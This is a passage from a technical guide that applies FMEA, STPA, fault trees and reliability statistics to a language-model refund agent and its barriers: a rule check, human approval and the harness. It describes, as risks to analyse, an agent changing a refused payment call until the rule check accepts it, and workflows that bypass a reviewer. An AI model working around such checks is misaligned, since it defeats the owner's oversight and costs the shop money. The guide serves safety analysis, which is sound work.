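The person who approves refunds above $200 would see none of these failures on a $60 kettle. Three repeated calls would pay out $180 without reaching that limit, because each one is a separate $60 refund. In the "omitted" row, neither barrier can help the customer, because both act only after the model requests a refund.

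The actions in the last column all change the harness or the shop's routine, so the shop can carry them out itself without a better model. They still work after the provider updates the model.

### Why the list closes

We can classify the agent's payment errors by pairing the calls it should have made in a month with the calls it did make. A missing call is an omission. An extra call either repeats an earlier refund or issues one that wasn't requested. Paired calls can differ only in their timing or their contents, which are an order number and an amount.

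That leaves only timing, and the table has a row for calls that come too early. A late call counts as omitted until it arrives, though a shop that promises refunds within five days may want a separate row for late calls. A malformed call that the harness cannot read is also an omission, because no payment happens. If the model calls a different tool by mistake, the payment call is omitted and the other tool receives an unrequested call.

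The argument doesn't depend on why the model went wrong. A confusing message, an unlucky random choice of token and a new model version all produce deviations that already have a row in the table. The same rows would work if a human clerk filled in the payment form.

Software can enforce this kind of completeness. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method for finding how each control action could be unsafe. A language model first proposes the possible losses, the hazards and a diagram of who controls what. Ordinary code then creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. STPA has four such types, so a refund agent that can pay, reply and look up orders has 3 × 4 = 12 slots. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies.

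The code guarantees that each slot exists, but the model writes the contents, so a slot can contain a weak explanation. The model also draws the diagram, and if it leaves out the ability to change a delivery address, that action gets no slots.

Similarly, the payment table is complete only for the tools and fields the analyst knows about. If a programmer adds a field for the destination account, the table needs a row for "wrong account", which could be the most serious failure. If the shop gives the agent a tool that runs any command the model writes, the table is still complete, but "wrong command" covers everything from a harmless typo to the deletion of the customer database. The guide words worked well on the payment call because that call can do only a few things.

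### Wrong numbers and wrong words

"Wrong amount" also covers many failures, but an analyst can divide amounts into ranges because they are numbers. Suppose a customer paid $300 for a coffee machine, and the shop owes $60 for a broken jug.

| Amount in the call | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than $60 | The customer gets too little |
| More than $60, up to $200 | The shop overpays by up to $140, and no person sees it |
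| More than $200, up to $300 | The shop overpays by up to $240 if the person approves it |
| More than $300 | The shop overpays by more than $240, but only if the rule check fails and the person approves it |

The ranges leave no gaps, and each has a known loss or a known barrier. The analyst can grade their severity separately.

The reply to the customer has no such scale. "Wrong text" could be a misspelt name, an outdated return address, another customer's address, a promise the shop does not intend to keep, or a statement that a cracked kettle is safe to plug in. Pan and colleagues cite a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

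FMEA grades a failure mode by the worst thing that could follow, so a single "wrong text" row would give a misspelt name the same grade as text that leads to an electric shock. If every agent that writes to customers has such a row at the top of its table, the ranking no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. The analyst can split the row into narrower failures, such as wrong addresses, wrong promises and wrong safety advice, but has to think of each kind of harm, with no guarantee that the list is complete.

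A practical remedy is to take the dangerous content out of the free text. The harness can insert the return address from a database and add the sentence "we have refunded you" only after the payment tool confirms the payment. Safety advice can come from a fixed page. Each change replaces part of the free text with something analysts can examine using guide words. The model could still write that the kettle is safe, so a "wrong text" row remains, but it covers less.

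The text and the tool call can also contradict each other. In one security scenario that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, an agent named the right computer in its text but entered a decoy in the field for the machine to contain. They found nothing in the protocol between agents that reconciles what the agents write in their text with what they enter in such fields. For the shop, an omitted refund does more harm if the reply confirms the payment, because a customer who expects the money may wait weeks before complaining, while one who is refused can object at once.

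### Accurate output that causes harm

A payment call can comply fully with the policy and still do damage. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) developed a scheme for such cases in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, as part of a NASA aviation safety project. A hazard contribution mode is a way that a machine-learning component's output can help bring about a hazardous state. The scheme has four modes, distinguished by whether the component's performance was expected (validation had led its developers to anticipate it) and whether its output was accurate or in error.

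The scheme depends on distinguishing three limits. The first is how close an output must be to the true or optimal value to count as accurate. The second is the requirement, which is usually looser, and an output that misses it has failed. The third is the safety threshold, which comes from the wider system.

Suppose a car's camera system measures the distance to the edge of its lane. A measurement counts as accurate if it is off by up to 10 cm, and the requirement allows an error of up to 30 cm. Where roadworks narrow the lane, any error above 5 cm is dangerous, so a measurement that is off by 8 cm is accurate but unsafe. One that is off by 20 cm is inaccurate and unsafe, although it meets the requirement. On a wide road where only errors above 50 cm are dangerous, an error of 40 cm would be a failure because it exceeds the requirement, but it would endanger nobody.

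Smith and colleagues also give examples in which the size of the error does not matter. A lane-keeping system may locate a line precisely and measure the distance to it correctly, but the line is an old marking no longer in use. This output is accurate and expected, because the developers knew about old markings and left them out of the training data.

Their example of unexpected and accurate output is a drone that has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which works in many situations. When another aircraft suddenly appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the drone banks left while the other aircraft banks right, they may collide.

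For the refund agent, with the shop's refund policy as the standard of accuracy, the four modes could look like this:

| | Accurate under the policy | In error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The agent refunds the exact price paid, but the customer's bank has already reversed the card payment. The shop knew that this happens and did not test for it. | The agent refunds the list price instead of the discounted price, as it occasionally did in tests. |
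| **Unexpected** | A group of fraudsters files hundreds of small claims with convincing fake photos, and the agent pays each one as the policy requires. | A customer pastes in a forwarded email about someone else's order, and the agent refunds that order. No test included such a message. |

The two errors on the right already have rows in the payment table, under "wrong amount" and "wrong order". The two cases on the left have none if a correct call means one that follows the policy. It is more useful to keep that definition, and then ask when each correct output could cause a loss, than to define a correct call as one that causes no harm. Under the second definition both cases would count as unrequested, but nobody could apply it to a log, because the log does not show what the bank did or who took the photos.

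Smith and colleagues intend their modes for use alongside FMEA. Some failure modes, such as an agent not greeting a customer, don't contribute to any hazard. Accurate output can also contribute to a hazard without being a failure.

The distinction between expected and unexpected problems is the weaker half of the scheme. Smith and colleagues think the two differ little in how they affect the system. An unexpected problem also becomes expected once somebody adds a test for it, as the same mistake would if the shop included forwarded emails in its tests. The distinction mainly affects the remedy. Developers can prevent expected problems with better training data and tests, but unexpected ones require protection while the system runs. For instance, the shop could add bank reversals to the order record and cap the total the agent may refund in a day.

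Accuracy also has to be measured against a standard. The researchers had classification, numerical estimates and reward-seeking behaviour in mind. A refund decision can be checked against the shop's policy, but an apology to an angry customer has no single best wording, so there may be no definite answer to whether a free-text output was accurate.

### FMEA of the development process

Manufacturers use process FMEA to examine how a product is made rather than the product itself. For a car part, the rows are steps such as drilling and welding, and the failure modes are ways a step can go wrong. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply this method to machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025). Most of them work for Torc Robotics, and their examples come mainly from autonomous vehicles. They divide development into eleven steps. In the first five, the team specifies the data it needs,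 gathers it, imports it, checks its quality and preprocesses it, which means cleaning it and converting it into a form suitable for training. In the next three, the team trains the model, tunes it and measures its performance. In the last three, the team deploys the model, validates it on data it has not seen, and studies feedback from real use.

They also provide a template with some of the columns already filled in. One row from the preprocessing step reads as follows:

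| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data processing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases |
| Best practice or control | Standardize data cleaning procedures |
| Effect on the higher-level system or customer | For the team to fill in |
| Severity, occurrence, detection and risk priority number | For the team to fill in |
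| Recommended actions and owner | For the team to fill in |

Suppose a team building a self-driving truck has unlabelled video frames, and its cleaning script deletes them. If most of those frames show roads at night, the model will train on too few night scenes. The team would record the effect as poorer detection of obstacles in the dark and score the row. It might also assign somebody to check what the script deletes.

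The next two rows for this step have practically the same failure mode. For the guide word "incorrect", the cause is wrongly scaled data, and for "too little", it is inadequate feature engineering, meaning that the team has not prepared the right inputs for the model. The guide words separated the failure modes at the payment call, but here they separate the causes, and a reader learns little more from the failure mode than that the step went badly.

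Some controls are also only loosely related to the failures they are meant to address. For data that arrives too late, Schmitt and colleagues suggest checking accuracy and completeness, which would not make it arrive sooner. The template is more useful as a checklist for a team's own analysis than as a finished analysis, and Schmitt and colleagues also present it as something to tailor.

The ML FMEA method was described in 2025 as still needing a worked example to demonstrate its benefits. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. The paper also adds two steps, based on experience with the method. The new "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. Without it, a team can list what might go wrong with its data but has little basis for judging which faults could hurt someone.

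The other new step covers constructing ground truth or reward signals. Ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct, and a reward signal is the score that a model learns to increase during training. For example, if the people who score a customer-service model's replies prefer agreeable ones, training could make the model more likely to give in to a customer with no valid claim. A table without this step might miss the problem, because all the data could be clean and the training could run perfectly.

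The 2026 paper also introduces scoring criteria written for machine learning, because the usual definitions of severity, occurrence and detection had proved ambiguous when applied to a development process. It matches the method's documents to the requirements of several safety standards.

A team that rents its model from a provider can fill in only part of such a table, because it has no control over how the provider collected data or trained the model. It does control deployment, validation and feedback. It also makes decisions that have no step of their own among the original eleven, such as how to word the standing instructions and which tools to include. A table for an agent built on a rented model should have rows for those decisions too.

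Even a complete process table would not show how the deployed agent behaves. A model built carefully can still refund the wrong order, and one that handles every common request correctly may have come from a careless process. The table does not give a probability of failure on demand. It also does not show whether the rule check would stop a particular wrong refund, because the rule check acts on payment calls and the table describes the work done before those calls.

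Schmitt and colleagues' list can supply causes for the payment table. It includes validation on an unrepresentative test set as a failure of the validation step. If the shop's tests contained no discounted orders, that may explain why nobody noticed the agent refunding list prices. The shop can correct the test set before its next release, but to learn how often the current agent overpays, it has to run the agent on discounted orders and count the overpayments.

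## Building a fault tree around a language model

The payment table lists what can go wrong at the payment call, one deviation at a time. A wrong call costs the shop money only if it also gets past the barriers. A fault tree shows which failures must coincide for that to happen.

### The refund agent's tree

The top event is that, during one demand, the shop pays a refund that its policy forbids. Omitted refunds and harmful replies need separate trees. Money leaves only through the payment tool, so the analyst starts there and works backwards. The tool pays a forbidden refund if the model proposes one, the rule check passes it and no person stops it. Nobody stops it if the amount is too small to need approval or the approver accepts it.

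- Forbidden refund paid (AND)
  - M: the model proposes a forbidden refund (0.02)
  - V: the rule check passes it (0.1)
  - No person stops it (OR)
    - S: the refund is $200 or less, so nobody has to approve it (0.6)
    - H: the approver passes it when asked (0.05)

The probabilities are illustrative. A V of 0.1 means that 10% of the forbidden refunds the model proposes fall into gaps in the rules, such as a claim without a photo. The rule check is ordinary code, so it doesn't let calls through at random.

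S is an ordinary event rather than a failure, since most refunds are small. Jahanian calls such an event an enabling condition, a circumstance in which other events can lead to the top event, and gives it a fixed probability instead of a failure rate.

In symbols, the tree is

T = M AND V AND (S OR H)

Multiplying this out gives two minimal cut sets, {M, V, S} and {M, V, H}. No single event is enough to cause a forbidden refund. The chance that no person stops it is 0.6 + 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.62, so

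P(T) = 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.00124,

or about one demand in 800.

The usual shortcut is to add the cut sets' probabilities, but this gives 0.0012 + 0.0001 = 0.0013, which is 5% too high because S is not rare. Jahanian instead factors out the events that all the cut sets share, here M and V, and combines only the rest. In this small tree, that gives the exact value, 0.00124. Both calculations still depend on the events being independent, but a convincing fake photo could mislead both the model and the approver.

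### Treating the model as certain to fail

M is the hardest of the four numbers to get, because the shop would need new tests for each model version and prompt. The analyst can avoid the problem by setting M to 1, which assumes the model proposes a forbidden refund on every demand. The result, 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.062, measures the barriers alone.

This number is enough to compare changes to the barriers, because M is in both cut sets and therefore multiplies the whole result. A change that halves the total does so whatever the value of M.

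| Change to the barriers | Result with M = 1 | Result with M = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.062 | 0.00124 |
| The approver misses 1% of forbidden refunds instead of 5% | 0.0604 | 0.00121 |
| The shop closes half the gaps in the rule check | 0.031 | 0.00062 |
| A lower approval limit lets only 20% of forbidden refunds skip approval | 0.024 | 0.00048 |

Training the approver barely lowers the result, because most forbidden refunds never reach a person. Lowering the limit cuts the result by about 60%. Even if the extra work made the approver three times as careless, the result would be 0.032, about half the original.

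Setting M to 1 also exposes unguarded routes to the top event. Suppose a programmer gives the agent a second tool that issues store credit without any check, and the shop counts undeserved credit as a forbidden refund. With M at 1, the top event becomes certain, so the tool is hard to overlook. An analyst who guessed that the model would misuse the tool once in 10,000 demands might have left it in place.

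The figure of 0.062 is an upper limit for any model, as long as the other three numbers hold. They may not hold for a new model version, which could make different mistakes that the rule check misses more often.

Medical device makers have used a similar assumption. The 2006 edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for their software told them to assume a 100% probability of any malfunction that could lead to a hazard. According to the Johner Institute, which advises such companies, the current wording limits the assumption to deciding a program's safety class, which determines how strictly the company must develop it. Under the amended standard, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the class depends on the harm that remains possible after controls outside the software, such as hardware, an independent program or a clinical procedure, so a manufacturer can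 add such a control and then assign a lower class. A separate IEC technical report, published in Britain as BSI's *Medical device software*, advises analysts to judge most software risks by severity alone because the probabilities are hard to estimate.

The Johner Institute objects to assuming a failure probability of 100% for anything beyond classification. A single test with the correct output refutes that figure, and under the assumption a program with no outside controls would almost never have an acceptable risk. For the shop's 1,000 requests a month, setting M = 1 gives 62 forbidden refunds, which is too pessimistic to be useful for a budget, while M = 0.02 gives about one.

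The 0.062 figure is also useless for choosing a model, because a model that errs on one demand in 1,000 gets the same figure as one that errs on every second demand. The shop can't use it to judge a new prompt or decide whether the provider's latest update is safe.

The method also needs barriers whose failure probabilities are easier to establish than the model's. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a machine-learning sensor with guards that detect when the system is about to leave its permitted range. It recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards, because the guards need more assurance than the sensor does, and learned behaviour may be impossible to verify. If the shop replaced its coded rule check with a second language model, V would be as uncertain as M, and setting M to 1 would gain little.

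### Retries

The tree allows the model one attempt per demand. Many harnesses return a refusal to the model as text and let it try again. If the shop's harness allows five attempts, and each has an independent 0.1 chance of passing the rule check, then

V = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

The probability of a forbidden refund rises fourfold, to about 0.005. With M at 1 it rises to 0.25.

The five attempts may be far from independent, though. If the model resends a refused call unchanged, the rule check refuses it again, and V stays at 0.1. But the model may change the call after a refusal, for instance by lowering the amount until the check accepts it. Suppose the chance of passing is 0.1 on the first attempt and 0.3 on each later one. V is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.78.

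V could therefore range from 0.1 to 0.78 in these examples, depending on how the model responds to a refusal. The shop can avoid estimating V by changing the harness so that the first refusal ends the demand or sends it to a person, which returns V to 0.1.

### Order and memory

An AND gate's output occurs once all its inputs have occurred, in any order. The shop's policy requires a photo before the refund is paid, but an AND gate combining "photo received" and "refund paid" gives the same result whichever comes first.

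Memory causes a related problem. Suppose the agent keeps notes about customers, and one note wrongly lists all of a customer's refunds as already approved by the shop. Until somebody deletes the note, it can affect each of that customer's later requests, so the analyst can no longer treat those requests as independent demands.

Agents often fail to correct such errors even when they have the information to do so. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of long tasks, found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, or 63% of all failures, no agent acted on the evidence. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty state. If a fault tree for agents like these has an AND gate with the inputs "an error occurs" and "the agent misses the evidence", the second input should have a probability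 close to 1.

The original error may also occur several steps before the visible failure. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (2025) traced failures back through workflow steps. About 40% of the root causes in model and agent steps were not where the failure appeared.

Dynamic fault trees are a partial remedy because they add gates whose output depends on timing. The simplest is the priority AND gate, whose output occurs only if its inputs occur in a set order. The classic example is a switch that should start a backup pump when the main pump fails. If the switch breaks before the main pump does, the backup never starts, but a later break has no effect because the backup is already running. Other gates represent spare parts that take over from failed ones, or a single event that disables several parts at once.

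The false note fits a priority AND gate because it can do harm only if it precedes the customer's request. Suppose that in a given month there is a 0.01 chance of a false note about a customer and a 0.2 chance that the customer asks for a refund. An ordinary AND gate gives a probability of 0.002 that both happen. If each event is equally likely to happen at any time in the month, the note comes first half the time, so the priority AND gate gives 0.001.

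Software often solves larger dynamic trees by converting each one into a Markov chain, which lists the states the system can be in and the probability or rate of each move between them. The retry calculation with 0.1 and then 0.3 was a small example, in which the state was whether the rule check had already refused a call.

The number of states grows quickly. Ten parts that can each be working or failed give 1,024 combinations. A Markov chain also requires the current state to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. This is realistic for a retry counter or a queue of approvals, but much less so for a model that rereads the whole conversation at every step, because two conversations that each contain two refusals may lead to quite different third attempts. Dynamic trees can therefore represent the harness's memory better than the model's.

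### Agents that choose their own steps

An analyst can draw a fault tree only for a system whose parts have a known arrangement. Some agent systems have such an arrangement, called a workflow, because the developer sets the steps and their connections in code. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts workflows with agents that organise their work purely through free-form prompting. Such agents may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition.

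*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes agents used at the company Westermo to look for the causes of failed nightly tests. The developers wrote the procedure into the prompts but did not enforce it in code. The agents chose their own tools and collected logs until they judged the evidence sufficient. Because the next run might take a different route, an analyst has no fixed graph to turn into a fault tree.

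An analyst can draw a completed run as a graph. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026) models a planner, an evaluator and a generator as a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities whose arrows cannot form a loop. The network is a simplified record of a run and omits the full control logic. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a separate graph for loops, because tracing an error from step to step does not catch agents that keep pursuing the same unresolved goal. Both approaches help explain past runs, but a fault tree must also cover runs that nobody has seen yet.

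The refund tree avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't show the model's steps separately. M covers everything the model does before the payment call, in whatever order, and the rule check examines every payment call. The tree remains valid if the agent looks up the order twice or not at all, but not if the agent gets another way to move money.

Limiting each agent's tools helps the analyst as well as the owner, because it removes events from the fault tree. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a system for X-ray experiments with 60 tools. A fixed keyword rule sends each query to one of five specialist agents, each with access only to the tools for its own work. The agent that moves the motors cannot call the tools that destructively overwrite files, regardless of its output, so an analyst can leave destructive overwriting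 out of that agent's tree.

A developer can also restore a fixed graph for each run. In *GraphFlow* (2026), the agent selects or proposes a workflow diagram, fills in the details and starts it. The diagram then runs under fixed rules. An analyst can examine every diagram in advance if the agent selects from a library, but somebody has to analyse each newly proposed diagram before it runs.

### Generating the tree from its parts

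Even with a fixed workflow, a hand-drawn tree goes out of date whenever a programmer changes the harness. In 1999, Papadopoulos and McDermid published a method that automates the drawing, called Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies (HiP-HOPS). The analyst gives each part a local failure expression, which states how its output can go wrong because of an internal fault or a wrong input. Software then works backwards from the system's output, replacing each wrong input with the expression of the part that produced it, until only basic events are left.

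For the refund agent, the analyst could include the code that looks up the order, with L for the event that it fetches the wrong one:

| Part | Wrong output | Local failure expression |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Wrong order record | L |
| Model | Forbidden call | M OR wrong order record |
| Rule check | Forbidden call passed | Forbidden call AND (V OR wrong order record) |
| Approval step | Forbidden refund paid | Forbidden call passed AND (S OR H) |

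Substituting backwards from the last row gives

T = (M OR L) AND (V OR L) AND (S OR H),

which simplifies to (L OR (M AND V)) AND (S OR H). There are now two further minimal cut sets, {L, S} and {L, H}. A wrong order record misleads the model and also defeats the rule check, which compares the refund with the wrong order's price. If the lookup fails once in 1,000 demands, the probability of a forbidden refund rises by half, from 0.00124 to 0.00186. The hand-drawn tree missed this, although each local expression is simple enough to write without thinking about the whole system.

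In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to language-model agents. They name a tool, HiP-HOPS-LLM, that can generate the failure logic from a workflow written in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. They wrote the expression for their experiment by hand and left automatic generation for future work, so the experiment tests the approach but not the tool.

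Their system reads pages from the European Chemicals Agency and returns the official hazard statements for a substance. Three different models read the same page, and a majority vote decides on each statement. Redundancy calculations often treat the vote as infallible, but Tunctürk and colleagues give it its own failure probability, v:

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail)

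However good the models are, the system cannot fail less often than the vote, which fails with probability v. In one calculation, a vote that failed on 5% of demands would erase most of the system's advantage over the second-best model alone.

Each model was run ten times on each of nine substances. On the substances with several hazard statements, the best model never failed in 70 runs, the second-best failed in 7 of 69, and the weakest failed in 30 of 70. The vote failed once in 70. Nine hand-picked substances are too few to show whether voting is better or worse than using the best model alone.

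The vote failed once, through a fallback that the handwritten expression had no branch for. A server error had removed one model's answer, so the harness used the other two and required them to agree. One of them had omitted a hazard statement, so the system lost it. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest that automatic generation could include the fallback, since it is part of the code.

### Faults in the fixed wiring

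Missing branches like that one are easier to find than the model's own mistakes, because the fault is in the code before anyone runs it. Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks for building agents. They classified 783 as workflow bugs, faults in how the developer connected the steps, and sorted those into six categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
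| Stalled and runaway workflows | A checking step always sends the work back for more analysis, so the run never ends |
| Broken data handoffs | A step sends a type of message that no later step accepts |
| Misrouted dispatch | A typing error directs the run to a step that does not exist |
| Corrupted shared state | Two parallel steps write to the same place, and one result disappears |
| Unwired subflows | A workflow inside another workflow never receives an input it needs |
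| Role and interrupt violations | A coordinating agent has tools it should not have, or a request for human approval comes at the wrong point |

These faults can be expensive. Chen and colleagues cite a runaway loop between agents that cost $47,000 on a job that should have cost less than $50.

Their tool, APSIS, looks for such bugs without running the workflow. It converts the code into a graph of steps, connections and shared data, and compares the graph with 12 patterns of known faults. In a test on 135 faulty workflows and the repaired version of each, APSIS flagged 113 of the faulty versions and 11 of the repaired ones, for a recall of 84% (the share of faults it found) and a precision of 91% (the share of its warnings that were right). The frameworks' own checks accepted all 135 faulty workflows. Three language models given the list of categories found 77% to 88% of the faults but wrongly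 flagged 49% to 67% of the repaired workflows.

About three quarters of the bugs cannot be seen in a plain diagram of steps and arrows. Two parallel steps that write to the same place may be harmless or lose data, depending on the rule for merging their results. When APSIS used only the plain structure, its recall fell to 50%. An analyst who draws a fault tree from such a diagram of the harness is likely to miss many of the same faults.

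Precision would be lower in ordinary use, because half of the test workflows were faulty. If only one workflow in ten had a bug, about 53% of the warnings would be correct at the same detection rates. That may still be acceptable for a check that takes less than a second.

The 783 bugs are also weak evidence of how often wiring, rather than the model, causes failures, because Chen and colleagues excluded reports about model quality and counted a bug only if it left a visible trace in the graph. The answer also depends on where researchers look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares 397 failures from academic literature with 1,196 from the software site GitHub. The academic cases were mostly about planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub cases were mostly about execution, tools and infrastructure. This difference may partly reflect what people notice and report, since a developer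 is unlikely to file a bug against LangGraph because a model misread a customer's message. In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, model and agent steps accounted for more than half of the root causes.

Chen and colleagues also ran APSIS on more than 40 active open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown bugs. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. In one project, the run could never reach the check meant to limit the number of loops. If the shop's limit of five attempts had this fault, a model that made 50 independent attempts would get past the rule check with probability 0.995.

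In another project, the workflow returned the final revision of its output without sending it past the reviewer. A similar fault in the shop's harness would add a basic event B, in which a payment call bypasses both barriers:

T = M AND (B OR (V AND (S OR H)))

If B occurred on 1% of forbidden calls, the result with M set to 1 would rise from 0.062 to 0.071. The shop can look for such a bypass in its own code. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a tool that reads an agent program's source code and maps how its prompts, models, tools and memory depend on one another. The analyst can use this map to check whether every path to the payment tool goes through the rule check. If a path does not, a programmer can close it, which removes B from the tree.

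## Estimating the model's failure probability from tests

The shop could compare barriers with M set to 1, but it needs an estimate of M to plan a budget or choose between two models. To get one, it can give the agent realistic requests with the payment tool disconnected and count how often the agent proposes a forbidden refund. A good agent rarely fails, though, so a test of practical size may contain few failures or none.

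### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the agent handles n test requests without a failure. If its true failure probability is p and the requests are independent draws from the operational profile, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996. The resulting p is a 95% upper confidence bound, which means that an agent with a higher failure probability would have less than a 5% chance of passing the whole test.

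The last column below assumes that a person needs one minute to check each result against the refund policy.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on p | Time to check the results |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 hours |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 500,000 hours |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure probability, not an estimate of it. After 300 tests without a failure, the true probability could be 0.9% or zero. The bound can also be wrong, because an agent that fails on exactly 1% of requests still has a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If a team tested twenty such agents, one would pass on average.

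The shop's assumed M of 0.02 is high enough for a small test to detect. An agent with that failure probability would get through 300 requests without a failure only 0.2% of the time. If the test finds no failures, the shop can use 0.01 as a cautious value for M in the fault tree, and the estimated probability of a forbidden refund falls from 0.00124 to 0.00062.

Failures raise the bound because the numerator grows from 3 with no failures to about 4.7 with one and about 6.3 with two. Two failures in 300 tests therefore give a bound of 2.1%. If the shop rewords the prompt until a failed request passes, it can't remove that failure from the count. The new prompt needs a new count on fresh requests, because the shop has adjusted it to pass the old ones.

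### Why more testing does not reach very low rates

The same calculation applies in aircraft engineering, where the targets are much stricter. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

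One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model. Developers record how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, then extend the trend to predict the final version's failure rate. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examine, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

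Faster testing helps more, at least for systems that receive few inputs. If a system receives one input a day in use and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli excluded this case because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. The refund agent is closer to the system with one input a day, since it receives about 1,000 requests a month and the shop can run thousands of tests in parallel overnight.

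The shop's bottleneck is checking the results. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also judge whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. At a minute per refund, 30 million checks would occupy 250 people for a year. A second language model could check faster. If it missed half of all forbidden refunds at random, the bound would only double. But if the same fake photos fool both models, the checker will miss the failures the shop is looking for.

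Others reached similar conclusions. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe that the most critical software often needs dependability near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, with the caveat that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

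A prediction about future requests shows why a longer test doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion and treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the next m will also go well is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 300 clean tests, the chance of another 300 clean requests is therefore only about 50%. To be 99% sure of a month of 1,000 requests without a failure, the shop would need about 99,000 clean tests. A record without failures supports strong confidence only about a number of future requests much smaller than the number of tests. An assessor who wants to claim more needs other evidence.

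### Adding prior evidence: HIP-LLM

An assessor can include such evidence by using Bayesian statistics. They write down a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believed before the test, and update it with the results. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a method called HIP-LLM.

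The assessor first divides the model's work into domains and each domain into subdomains. For the shop, refunds could be a domain, with damaged goods, late deliveries and wrong items as subdomains. The assessor then tests each subdomain and counts the successes.

A Beta distribution describes the belief about each subdomain's success probability. Its parameters, α and β, work like counts of earlier successes and failures. After C successes in N tests, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + C, β + N − C). For example, if an assessor starts with Beta(9, 1) and runs 30 tests without a failure, the result is Beta(39, 1), which gives an expected failure probability of 1/40, or 2.5%.

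Subdomains of the same domain share a prior, because a model that handles damaged goods well probably handles late deliveries well too. The prior has a mean μ and a strength ν, the number of earlier tests it is equivalent to. The assessor also doesn't know μ and ν, so they assign them distributions, called hyperpriors, and update these with the results from all the subdomains.

Sharing information across subdomains matters most when a subdomain has few tests. Suppose results from the other subdomains give a μ of 95% and a ν of 60, and a new subdomain has 16 successes in 20 tests. Its own success rate is 80%, but the combined estimate is (57 + 16)/(60 + 20), or 91%. With 1,600 successes in 2,000 tests, the combined estimate would be 80.4%, close to the subdomain's own rate. (The full model would also lower μ and ν a little because of the poor results.) Sharing makes the estimate from a small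 sample steadier, but 91% is too optimistic if the new subdomain really is harder.

The method's main change is to replace the single prior with a set of priors. A second assessor might hold a prior worth 99 successes and one failure. After the same 30 clean tests, this assessor would estimate a failure probability of 1/130, or 0.8%. The result is a range from 0.8% to 2.5%, which shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior. With 3,000 tests and 30 failures, both assessors would estimate about 1%.

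In practice the assessor gives a range for each parameter of the hyperpriors and needs to choose these ranges carefully. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider somebody who believes that a domain's success rate is between 80% and 90%. They express this belief with a between 8 and 18 and b between 2 and 4, where the mean is a/(a + b). But a = 8 and b = 4 give a mean of 67%, so these ranges allow priors more pessimistic than the person intended.

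Finally, the method weights the estimates for each subdomain and domain by their share of the operational profile and adds them up. The output is a pair of curves that enclose all the distributions the set of priors allows. The assessor can read off a range for the probability of completing the next task, or a series of tasks, without a failure.

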